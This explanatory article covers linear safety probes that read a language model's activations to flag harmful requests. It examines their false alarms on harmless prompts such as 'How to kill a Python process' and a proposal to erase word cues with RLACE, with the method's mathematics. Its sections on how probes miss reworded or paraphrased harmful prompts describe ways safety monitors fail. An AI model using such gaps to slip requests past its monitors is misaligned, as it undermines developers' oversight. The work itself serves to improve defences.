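# Erasing word cues from AI safety probes with linear concept erasure (RLACE)

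## Safety probes and the proposal to erase word cues

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal state while the model processes a request, and flags the request if that state resembles the states that harmful requests produce. Such probes often react to alarming words in harmless requests. For example, "How to kill a Python process" is a routine programming question about stopping a running program. It belongs to the safe part of XSTest, a test suite in which harmless prompts contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that their probes wrongly flagged between 40 and 80 percent of these safe prompts.

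One proposed repair is to remove the word cues from the model's activations. If some direction in the activations encodes the presence of words such as "kill", one could find that direction, delete it, and train the probe on what remains. RLACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) is one of several algorithms that find and delete such directions. Whether the repair can work depends on the geometric relationship between the model's representations of wording and harm.

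### How a probe works

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation, hidden state or representation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, each activation has 4,096 numbers. The model learns during training to compute numbers that help it predict the next token, without anyone assigning them a meaning. The layers mix in information from earlier tokens, so the activation of a prompt's last token depends on the whole prompt and may well encode whether the prompt asks for something harmful.

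To train a probe, a developer collects prompts labeled "harmful" or "harmless", runs them through the model, stores the activations from one layer and fits an ordinary classifier to them. This doesn't change the model. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last token's activation in the last layer and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averaged the activations of the last eight tokens at a single layer and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of the harmful label.

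A linear probe comes down to one formula:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The term w·x is the sum of each number in x multiplied by its weight. The probe labels the activation harmful if the score is above some threshold, often zero.

Developers want probes because they are cheap to run. The obvious alternative is a second language model that reads every exchange, which can double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe uses activations that the monitored model already computes, so the only added expense is the probe's own arithmetic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probe, which is more elaborate than a single weighted sum, costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, for comparable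 accuracy in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They also tried a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model classifies the rest. With about 8 percent of prompts going to the language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

This work contributed to probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. OpenAI also added "activation classifiers" for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The same document warns users that the safeguards for its newer model, Astra, will as a whole occasionally slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. It does not trace these false alarms to particular words. Still, one would expect word cues to cause trouble in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful prompts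 there closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones.

### Directions and projection

Because w has as many entries as x, x can be drawn as a point and w as an arrow in the same space. The score depends only on how far the point lies along the arrow. As Tsatsos notes, moving the point at right angles to the arrow does not change the score. A direction is such an arrow with its length ignored. A direction encodes a property if an activation's position along it can be used to predict that property.

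A two-dimensional example shows how a probe can rely more on wording than on intent. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, east and north. East rises with how alarming a prompt's wording is, and north rises with how harmful its intent is. The training set contains harmless prompts in mild words, near the point (0, 0), and harmful prompts in alarming words, near (4, 2). A classifier with its boundary halfway between the two groups has the score 2 × east + north − 5. It makes no mistakes on the training set, but it gives wording twice the weight of intent because the groups are twice as far apart in wording.

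The probe fails on prompts that combine the two features differently. The Python question has alarming wording but harmless intent, which puts it at (4, 0). It scores 3, so the probe wrongly flags it. A request for help with a murder, written without any violent words, sits at (0, 2) and scores −3, so the probe lets it through. The probe relies on a spurious correlation. The wording matched the label throughout the training data but was not what made the label correct, and the training set had no examples where relying on the wording would have given the wrong answer.

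Orthogonal projection then deletes the east–west information by setting every point's east coordinate to zero and leaving its north coordinate unchanged. The harmful training prompts move to (0, 2), the harmless ones stay at (0, 0), and a new probe trained on these points has the score north − 1.

| Prompt | Position | Score before | Position after projection | Score of the new probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
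| Mild words, harmless | (0, 0) | −5 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Alarming words, harmless (the Python question) | (4, 0) | +3 | (0, 0) | −1 |
| Mild words, harmful | (0, 2) | −3 | (0, 2) | +1 |
| Alarming words, harmful | (4, 2) | +5 | (0, 2) | +1 |

In a real model, the unwanted direction will almost never line up with one of the 4,096 coordinates, but will combine all of them. The operation is still the same. It measures how far the activation lies along the unwanted direction and subtracts that component. The activation's components in the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to that direction don't change.

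The toy example makes two assumptions that make erasure easier. Wording and intent are at right angles, so deleting one leaves the other intact, and wording lies along a single direction. Neither assumption necessarily holds in a language model.

### The proposal

A word cue is a word or set of words whose presence goes with the harmful label in the training data without making a request harmful. The lexical axis is the direction in activation space along which prompts with the cue differ from prompts without it. The proposal is then:

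1. Label a set of prompts for the word cue alone. "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" both get a 1.
2. Run the prompts through the model, take the activations at the layer that the probe will use, and find the direction that encodes the cue label. RLACE does this through a contest between a classifier that tries to predict the label and an eraser that tries to prevent it.
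3. Project that direction out of every activation, both in training and later in use.
4. Train the safety probe on the projected activations with the ordinary harmful and harmless labels.

The first step takes little work because a program can search for the words. But it requires prompts in which the cue appears with both harmful and harmless intent. If every prompt containing "kill" were harmful and every other prompt harmless, the cue label and the harm label would be identical, and no algorithm could tell the two directions apart. XSTest meets this requirement by design, because each of its ten types of safe prompt has harmful counterparts with the same alarming words.

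For a linear probe, steps 3 and 4 are equivalent to fitting an ordinary linear probe whose weight vector must be perpendicular to the lexical axis. This is because projecting the activation gives the same score as keeping the original activation and removing the weights' component along that axis. Erasure can only stop the fit from relying on one particular shortcut, and it adds no information about harm.

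An erasure succeeds if the cue can no longer be predicted from the activations but harm still can. Both conditions have to be tested, because a method that erased everything would meet the first.

### Where the proposal comes from

No published paper appears to state this proposal for harmful-request probes, and no direct test of it has turned up as of October 2026. *The Illusion of Intent* shares the proposal's premise, describing linear safety probes as "sophisticated keyword counters", but it recommends a different way of training instead, on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary and differ in intent.

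Concept erasure is a general method that has been used on concepts other than word cues. Fairness is the familiar application, where erasure can make sensitive information such as gender or race less salient to a model, as *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) recounts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied RLACE to language-model activations, erasing the direction that separates a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. It measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. In five models, erasure lowered AUROC from between 0.77 and 0.94 to between 0.48 and 0.51. RLACE can therefore remove a linear signal from activations of this kind. But that experiment erased the concept the probe was meant to detect, in order to confirm that the direction mattered. The word-cue proposal requires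 the probe to keep detecting its target after a neighbouring concept is erased, and the experiment does not show how well the target would survive.

The closest related work is on deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on other kinds. They split the training activations into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and kept the top 100. A language model then described each component from the examples at its two extremes and rated how likely it was to carry over to new settings. Limiting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. A search using labelled test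 data found small sets of components that reached 0.929 and 0.832, respectively.

A probe restricted to the components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the unrestricted probe, which fits the idea that probes lean on surface features of their training set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a benefit from projecting activations onto a few axes, built from honest, deceptive and other personas, before training the probe.

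These results show that restricting a probe to part of the activation space can help it transfer, which makes the word-cue proposal more plausible than it would be from geometry alone. They don't test the proposal itself, because both methods choose directions to keep, while the proposal deletes one, and neither method uses labels for a word cue.

### Other uses of the term

"Concept erasure" also covers interventions that change what a model writes. These are meant to remove the concept of harm, which a safety probe needs to keep. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful content, such as racial hate and employment scams, and used the resulting directions to alter the model's internal state as it ran, aiming to make its output less harmful. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examine such interventions as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written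 to get around a model's safety training.

The repair discussed here edits only a copy of the activations, the one that goes to the probe. If the erasure goes wrong, the probe becomes less accurate, but the model's answers don't change. In contrast, *LEACE* (2023) introduces "concept scrubbing", which erases a concept at every layer of the running model, so that each layer computes from what the previous erasures left. Mistakes in scrubbing can ruin the model's output. The same paper argues that an older method, INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), damages so much useful information that applying it at several layers reduces the text to gibberish.

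In image generation, concept erasure instead means changing a model so that it no longer depicts a given subject, such as a celebrity. *ACE* (2025), for example, does this to a diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators.

### The positions

One of three broad views on the Python question is to erase the lexical axis. The argument is that the model's activations probably distinguish killing a process from killing a person, but the probe misses this distinction because wording was an easier way to predict the training labels. If so, erasing the word cues would leave the probe to rely on the distinction itself.

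Erasure could fail in two ways. People who want help with a killing tend to use the word "kill", so the lexical direction may overlap with the direction for harm, and erasing it would then remove some of the information the probe needs. Erasure may also leave part of the cue in place, because a linear method can miss traces of the wording that are encoded nonlinearly.

Developers can also leave the activations alone and change the training data or the probe. *The Illusion of Intent* takes this approach with paired prompts, and Kramár and colleagues concluded that their probes needed both a better architecture and more diverse training data to generalise broadly. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that deception probes that failed when the style changed recovered almost completely once the training set included varied styles, with a mean AUROC of about 0.98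 on styles not in the training set. If the result also holds for single-word cues in probes for harmful requests, a developer who can write more varied prompts may have little need for erasure.

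## How much safety probes depend on wording

Erasing word cues can help a probe only if the probe relies on them. The most detailed evidence that safety probes rely on word cues comes from *False Sense of Security*, which Wang and colleagues circulated in 2025 and published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They trained probes on seven instruction-tuned models, from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and found that the probes relied heavily on surface features. Vocabulary was only one of those features, and the format of a request may matter just as much.

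### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues held back a fifth of the same data for testing, and the probes classified more than 98 percent of those held-back prompts correctly.

They then tried prompts from other collections. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of general-purpose instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were tested on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. Accuracy was 79 to 95 percent on Dolly, but only 0 to 31 percent on HarmBench and 0.4 to 43 percent on AdvBench. Larger models did not fix the problem. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught about one harmful prompt in 200.

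Each test set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on HarmBench is the share of prompts that the probe flags. A probe that never flagged anything would have 0 percent accuracy on HarmBench and 100 percent on Dolly. This means that 50 percent is not a chance baseline, and very low accuracy on HarmBench could just mean that the threshold is too high for the new prompts. The probe might still give harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, in which case a lower threshold would fix the problem.

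For some of these probes, though, the threshold can't fully explain the errors. A probe that ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. In six of the seven models, however, the ForbiddenQuestions probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For example, the probe for Gemma-3-27b flagged 10 percent of Dolly and none of HarmBench.

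One possible explanation is that the probes learned to recognise questions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could separate them by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then miss most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, which are direct instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their next experiments also suggest that the probes rely on format.

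### Vocabulary or format

Wang and colleagues first tested how well word counts alone could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which compare how often each word or short run of words (an n-gram) occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts. These classifiers don't use a language model's activations, yet their accuracy on held-back prompts from the training collections was between 0.84 and 1.00, and mostly above 0.95.

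This shows that high accuracy on such data is very weak evidence that a probe detects intent. It doesn't prove that the probes count words, since a probe that detected intent perfectly would also do well on the same data.

In the more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence structure of harmful prompts but had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the original harmful prompts and on Alpaca or Dolly, correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these "cleaned" prompts as harmless and flagged the other 63 to 92 percent.

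GPT-4o then paraphrased cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, using different sentence structures. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent.

| Test prompts | Correct decision | Accuracy | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | Don't flag | 79–95% | 5–21% |
| HarmBench, unseen in training | Flag | 0–31% | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, unseen in training | Flag | 0.4–43% | 0.4–43% |
| Cleaned harmful prompts | Don't flag | 8–37% | 63–92% |
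| Cleaned and paraphrased prompts | Don't flag | 83–100% | 0–17% |
| Safe XSTest prompts | Don't flag | 20–60% | 40–80% |

The cleaned prompts are a problem for the proposal to erase word cues. "How to make a bread" contains no alarming word, so it should already sit near the harmless end of an axis that tracks words such as "bomb", and deleting that axis would barely change the prompt's representation. A probe retrained after the deletion might depend on format even more, because format would still predict the training labels and the competing word cue would be gone.

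A developer could also try to erase format, but would first need labels for it. A program can search for the word "kill" much more easily than it can recognise the template a particular dataset uses.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to substitute harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". Some cleaned prompts may therefore be nonsense, and the probes may have reacted to that. They also paraphrased only the cleaned prompts, so they couldn't check whether the probes still caught the harmful originals when paraphrased the same way. GPT-4o's paraphrases may make any request look harmless to these probes.

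The false alarms on safe XSTest prompts are the most direct evidence of a vocabulary problem, but their cause is mixed. "How to kill a Python process" shares both the word "kill" and the opening "How to" with many harmful requests. Changing the prompt to "How to stop a Python process" and scoring it again could separate the effects of these two features. Wang and colleagues do not report this test, so the share of these false alarms due to vocabulary alone is unknown.

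Changing the probe made little difference. Probes using activations from the first, middle or last layer caught between 23 and 46 percent of AdvBench. On Gemma-3-4b, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on cleaned prompts as the original support vector machine, with accuracies of roughly 23 to 30 percent. First-layer probes still reached 94 to 98 percent on held-out prompts from their training collections. The model has done very little processing by that layer, which again suggests that shallow features are enough to separate these datasets.

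Wang and colleagues also asked three models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were harmful. The models did much better than the probes, answering correctly on 96.5 to 100 percent of prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. If they are right, a better probe could find that knowledge once the word cues are erased.

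That doesn't necessarily follow, because word counting can also separate ordinary collections like these, which include neither the cleaned prompts nor XSTest. The model may also work out the answer only because someone asked, so the activations that a probe reads while the model processes a bare request might not contain that answer.

### What happens when the words disappear

*The Illusion of Intent*, which appears on the site of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a larger effect. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models after highly predictive words were removed.

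Some drop in AUROC is unsurprising, because deleting "bomb" from "How to make a bomb" also deletes the harm. Even a perfect detector of intent would do worse if the prompt kept its "malicious" label. But if the probe had only lost information, harmful and harmless prompts would receive similar scores and AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that when one harmful and one harmless prompt are picked at random, the harmless one gets the higher score more than nine times out of ten. The probe still separates the classes but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing the sign of every score would give an AUROC above 0.90.

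Losing a cue does not by itself produce such a reversal. In the east–north example, a harmful request without alarming words scores −3, which is still higher than the −5 of a mild, harmless prompt. Something else has to push the harmful prompts down or the harmless ones up, and there are at least three ways this could happen:

- The harmless prompts may keep their alarming words while the harmful ones lose theirs. The Python question then scores +3 and the murder request −3, so a probe that mostly counts keywords ranks them backwards.
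- The probe may give some other feature a negative weight. Suppose it scores prompts by 3 × alarming words − number of sentences. A harmful prompt with two alarming words and three sentences scores 3, and a harmless one with no alarming words and one sentence scores −1. Without its alarming words, the harmful prompt drops to −3.
- Deleting words may leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. If their activations all move the same way, the probe could give them all very low scores.

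If the harmless prompts kept their alarming words, the reversal is direct evidence that the probe counts keywords. Under the other two explanations, some of the remaining separation comes from length or damaged grammar, and a probe retrained after erasing the word cue could learn to use length or grammar instead.

The result also seems to conflict with the finding that probes kept flagging cleaned prompts, whose harmful words had been replaced, but both are compatible with probes that use several surface cues in proportions that vary with the training data. Replacing a word preserves the sentence around it, while deleting one may not. The measures also differ, because Wang and colleagues counted flags at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends on how the altered prompts rank against harmless ones.

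### Why a probe would prefer wording

The east–north probe gave wording more weight because wording separated the two training groups more than intent did. To generalize this, we can take the average activation of mild, harmless prompts as the origin. Let a be the shift in activation from alarming wording, and b the shift from harmful intent. If the training set contains only mild, harmless prompts and alarming, harmful ones, the two class averages are 0 and a + b.

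A mean-difference probe uses the difference between these averages as its weights, so w = a + b. Placing the threshold halfway between the classes puts it at

|a + b|²/2 = |a|²/2 + |b|²/2 + a·b

A harmless prompt with alarming words sits at a and scores

a·(a + b) = |a|² + a·b

This is above the threshold exactly when |a| is greater than |b|, and the same calculation shows that the probe misses a harmful request in mild words under the same condition. So the feature that moves the activation further determines the probe's output. The angle between the two shifts doesn't affect this result, but it matters a great deal when someone tries to delete one of them.

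This assumes that the shifts add up, and other linear classifiers also depend on how much the activations vary within each class. Still, it suggests that safety probes differ in how much they depend on wording, because the lengths of a and b can vary with the model, the layer, the dataset and the way a developer combines the activations of different tokens. For example, style may affect nearly every token in a prompt while intent may depend on only a few, which would give style more weight in a probe that averages over tokens.

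### Inside a toxicity probe

The evidence so far about what a probe uses comes from its mistakes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) examines the computation that produces a probe's score. The researchers replaced parts of Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which approximate the model's computation using a small number of active features that people can often interpret. They then traced which features contributed to the scores of linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness.

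Two features in the first layer provided most of the signal that predicted the toxicity probe's score. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity or rationality, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The insult feature is active in about half of the prompts, where it shifts the score substantially. Palit and colleagues describe the result as a "lexically grounded circuit".

Removing the traced features that contributed to the toxicity score but not to the model's next word cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. This supports the tracing method, but the test removed the whole group of features, so it does not isolate the effect of the two lexical ones.

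The training data came in pairs meant to separate toxicity from surface keywords, but pairing alone evidently doesn't guarantee this. If two sentences have the same meaning and only one is rude, their wording distinguishes them. *The Illusion of Intent* recommends pairs that use the same vocabulary, which would avoid this problem.

A toxicity probe should react to slurs, because a slur is often what makes a sentence toxic, so this doesn't prove that the probe is faulty. The word "kill" doesn't make a request harmful in the same way. The truthfulness probe had no comparable switch in the first layer, and its features were mostly in the middle of the network. How much a probe relies on early word features therefore varies with the concept.

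### Probes that resist misleading words

Some probes detect more than keywords. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to make three yes-or-no judgments about requests to an AI system with access to tools: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. None of these judgments is about harm, but the experiment also tests whether probes rely on keywords as a shortcut.

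Choo and colleagues wrote 220 test requests with GPT-5's help, each containing words that point to a wrong answer. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that live inventory must be checked, but the request already contains the answer.

Across four models, the probes got all three judgments right on 58 to 62 percent of these requests. Three classifiers given only the text did so on 36 to 39 percent. Two of these used words and short character or word sequences, and the third used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries from a separate language model. The probes must therefore have used information that these classifiers did not capture.

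The misleading words still made the probes considerably less accurate than they were on ordinary test requests, where they were right 92.5 to 94.8 percent of the time. The effect was also uneven for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy on the targeted judgment at 97 percent for changes to the world, but only 73 percent for outside information and 67 percent for processing.

The training data may explain part of the probes' success. Half of it came from groups of eight requests about the same scenario, one for each combination of the three answers, so a topic such as travel couldn't predict the answer within a group. The harmful and harmless collections that Wang and colleagues used are not balanced this way. The experiment does not isolate the effect of this design, but it shows that linear probes can do more than count keywords.

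### Directions that separate harm from alarming language

Two papers by the same researcher offer evidence about harm itself. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used only 200 harmless Alpaca prompts for training. It found the direction along which their activations varied most, then scored new prompts by how unusual their angle to this direction was. In six variants of two small Qwen models, this method separated AdvBench prompts from the safe XSTest prompts with an AUROC of 1.000.

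A perfect score may not rule out keyword counting, because the harmful prompts formed an unusually tight cluster. Their angles varied by only about 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench's narrow sentence template is the simplest explanation for this clustering.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026), the follow-up paper, reports an even simpler cue. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt did, so final punctuation alone separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. The earlier paper used the activation of the last token and describes no step that removes punctuation. For AdvBench, that token may have been the full stop.

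For the follow-up, Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation, fitted directions to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, and tested them on collections not used in the fitting. Averaged over 12 models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, AUROC against the safe XSTest prompts was 0.979 for HarmBench and 0.975 for JailbreakBench. Against Alpaca, it was 0.961 and 0.962. The XSTest results are the best evidence here that a linear probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming.

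This result also contrasts sharply with the failure of Wang and colleagues' probes on HarmBench. The measure may explain part of the difference, since AUROC does not depend on a threshold. The training data also differed. AdvBench contains direct instructions, so a probe trained on it can't separate harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts just by detecting questions.

Surface cues could still account for some of the success. Suppose a probe gives one point for alarming words and one for the form of an instruction. A harmful instruction would score 2, an Alpaca instruction would score 1 for its form, and a safe XSTest question would score 1 for its words. This probe would separate the harmful prompts from both harmless sets without representing intent. A stricter test, which neither paper reports, would compare the safe XSTest prompts with their harmful counterparts in XSTest.

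Directions with high AUROC can still make errors that matter in use. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, the directions missed about 20 percent of harmful ones on average.

Llorente-Saguer fitted harm directions to two summaries of the same activations: the last token's activations, and the largest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens. The directions were about 73 degrees apart, and deleting the last-token direction left detection with the other summary almost unchanged. If word cues behave similarly, a lexical axis found in last-token activations may not help with a probe that combines many tokens, and a developer would have to find the axis in the same kind of activation that the probe reads.

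### Which probes have a vocabulary problem

The repair assumes that safety probes rely on word cues. This is most plausible for probes trained on one public collection of harmful prompts and one of general instructions. Such probes clearly use surface cues, and their false alarms on XSTest suggest that alarming words are among them. But the results on cleaned prompts show that vocabulary is not the only cue, and the full stops in AdvBench show how easily a dataset can introduce another. The assumption is less plausible for probes whose training data breaks the link between wording and label. None of these experiments tests the production probes at Google or OpenAI.

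Before trying to erase anything, a developer can test whether a probe relies on alarming words. The test takes harmless prompts that the probe wrongly flags, replaces the alarming words with neutral ones, leaves the rest of each sentence unchanged, and scores the prompts again. If most of them fall below the threshold, the probe was relying on those words, and erasure might help. If they stay above it, as most of the cleaned prompts did, deleting the lexical axis is the wrong fix.

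## How RLACE finds and removes a direction

To erase a word cue, RLACE searches for a direction whose deletion leaves even the best new linear classifier no better than guessing at detecting the cue. Training a single linear classifier to detect the cue and deleting the direction of its weights often fails to erase it, because a new classifier trained on the projected activations can still detect the cue.

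Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* and tested it mainly on gender. It needs only activations and a label for each one, so the label can also record whether a prompt contains the word "kill". Later work showed that for a yes-or-no label like this, a simple formula gives the direction to remove: subtract the average activation of prompts without the cue from the average activation of prompts with it.

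### The game

Let D be the number of entries in an activation (4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B) and k the number of directions to remove. The k directions form the rows of a matrix W. Each row has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The projection that removes them is

P = I − WᵀW

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Wx lists how far x lies along each of the k directions, and WᵀWx is the part of x made up of those components. So Px is x with that part subtracted. For a single direction u, this is Px = x − (u·x)u.

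RLACE finds P through a game between two players. The classifier has weights θ and predicts the cue label y from the score θ·Px. The eraser chooses P. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are, and the two players pull it in opposite directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

The sum runs over all the labelled prompts. For a yes-or-no label, the loss is usually the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The eraser may remove only k directions, so it can't maximise the loss by deleting everything. Ravfogel and colleagues advise using the smallest k that maximises the loss, to limit the damage to the activations.

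The labels in this game mark only the word cue, and the safety probe is not involved, so the objective does not reward the eraser for keeping information about harm. Only the limit on how many directions the eraser can remove protects that information.

### Relaxing the problem

Gradient methods improve a matrix through many small changes, but a small change to a projection usually gives a matrix that is not a projection. The set of projections is also not convex, so the average of two projections can fail to be one. For example, one projection in the plane deletes the east coordinate and another deletes the north coordinate. Their average halves both coordinates, so it is not a projection.

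RLACE therefore lets the eraser search a larger set called the Fantope, the convex hull of the projections, which contains all of their weighted averages. Every matrix in this set is symmetric, so it scales space along D perpendicular directions by factors called eigenvalues. A projection that removes k directions has k eigenvalues equal to 0 and D − k equal to 1. Other matrices in the Fantope can have eigenvalues anywhere between 0 and 1, as long as they add up to D − k.

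RLACE uses the matrices between the true projections only during the search and returns a true projection at the end. The matrices in between are poor erasers. If one of them shrinks the cue direction to a fifth of its original size, a new classifier can multiply its weight on that direction by five and predict the cue as well as before.

### The loop

The algorithm starts with a random classifier and a random matrix P, and then repeats the first three of these steps:

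1. With P fixed, change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. With θ fixed, change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Move P to the nearest matrix in the Fantope. To do this, make P symmetric, compute its eigenvalues, subtract the same number from all of them, and set any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A simple numerical search finds the number that makes the total come out right.
4. At the end, round P to a true projection by setting the k smallest eigenvalues to 0 and the others to 1.

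Suppose D is 3 and k is 1, so the eigenvalues must add up to 2. After an eraser step they might be 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2, and capping the first at 1 brings the total to 2. If the algorithm stopped here, rounding would delete the direction with the eigenvalue of 0.2 and keep the other two at full size.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds on word vectors with 300 entries. The loss did not converge smoothly, because the eraser and the classifier were each updated in response to the other. So after every 1,000 batches, they froze the eraser, trained a classifier against it until the classifier stopped improving, and recorded that classifier's loss. They kept the eraser with the highest loss. They needed this check because an eraser that works against the current classifier may still fail against a newly trained one.

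"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" describes the relaxed game as convex–concave, a well-behaved kind in which one player minimizes a bowl-shaped function and the other maximizes a dome-shaped one. This doesn't seem right for the logistic loss, because the score θ·Px is linear in P, which makes the loss bowl-shaped in P as well. The eraser is therefore maximizing a bowl-shaped function. On a convex set, such a function reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of the Fantope are the true projections. This may explain why RLACE tends to end up close to a projection, but it also means that the eraser could get stuck at a corner that isn't the best one.

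The third step is slow for large activations, because the computation needed to find all the eigenvalues grows roughly with the cube of D. Going from 300 entries to 4,096 multiplies that computation by about 2,500. For activations from the language model BERT, Ravfogel and colleagues first reduced the data to 300 principal components. A developer could do the same with a safety probe, but would have to check that the discarded components don't contain information about harm.

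### An error in the published constraint

The paper's formula for the Fantope requires the trace of P (the sum of its eigenvalues) to equal k, but a projection that removes k directions must have trace D − k. Following the formula literally with k = 1 would keep a single direction and delete the other 4,095.

The paper's results suggest where the discrepancy comes from. With k = 6, Ravfogel and colleagues found six eigenvalues close to 1 and the rest close to 0. A matrix that removed six directions would instead have six eigenvalues close to 0 and the rest close to 1. Their optimised matrix therefore appears to be WᵀW, which picks out the part to be removed, and its trace is indeed k.

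RLACE can use either of two matrices, as long as the classifier's input and the final rounding match the choice. One version constrains P to a trace of D − k and gives the classifier Px, while the other constrains Q = WᵀW to a trace of k and gives the classifier x − Qx. In the final rounding, the directions to delete are the eigenvectors of P with the smallest eigenvalues, or the eigenvectors of Q with the largest.

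### The solution for squared loss

If the classifier is a least-squares regression, the game has an exact solution and needs no loop. Let X be the matrix with one activation per row and y the list of labels, both with their averages subtracted. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the eraser should remove the single direction

c = Xᵀy

The vector c is the covariance between the activations and the label, up to a constant factor. Each entry of c measures how strongly the corresponding entry of the activation varies with the label.

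Least-squares regression relies entirely on this covariance to predict the label from the inputs. After the projection, the covariance is zero, so the best weights are all zero and the regression predicts the average label for every prompt. No eraser can raise the regression's error any further, because setting the weights to zero always gives this same error, so removing more directions would not help.

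Subtracting the averages matters. If the labels are 0 and 1 and neither the activations nor the labels are centred, Xᵀy is the sum of the activations of all prompts with the cue. Much of that sum reflects what all prompts have in common.

### Why deleting the classifier's direction fails

The older method, INLP, trains a classifier for the concept, removes the direction of its weights, and repeats this on what remains until a new classifier can't predict the concept. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced INLP, proves that each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so removing them all is still an orthogonal projection. It also notes that one round is usually not enough, because several directions can each encode part of the concept.

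A set of four activations from *LEACE* shows why. In each activation, the first number is unrelated to the cue. The second is the first plus 1 if the cue is present, or the first minus 1 if it is absent.

| Cue | Activation | Classifier's direction deleted | Covariance direction deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) |
| Absent | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
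| Present | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Absent | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) |

The best classifier has weights (−1, 1), so it subtracts the first number from the second, which gives exactly +1 or −1. The first number alone does not predict the cue, and the classifier uses it only to cancel noise in the second.

Deleting the direction (−1, 1) leaves the four points spread along a diagonal. A new classifier can label every point above (1, 1) "present" and get three of the four right. INLP would then delete the diagonal too, moving every point to (0, 0). This erases the cue, but it also destroys the first number, which is unrelated to the cue. Deleting the covariance direction, (0, 1), removes the cue in one step and keeps the first number.

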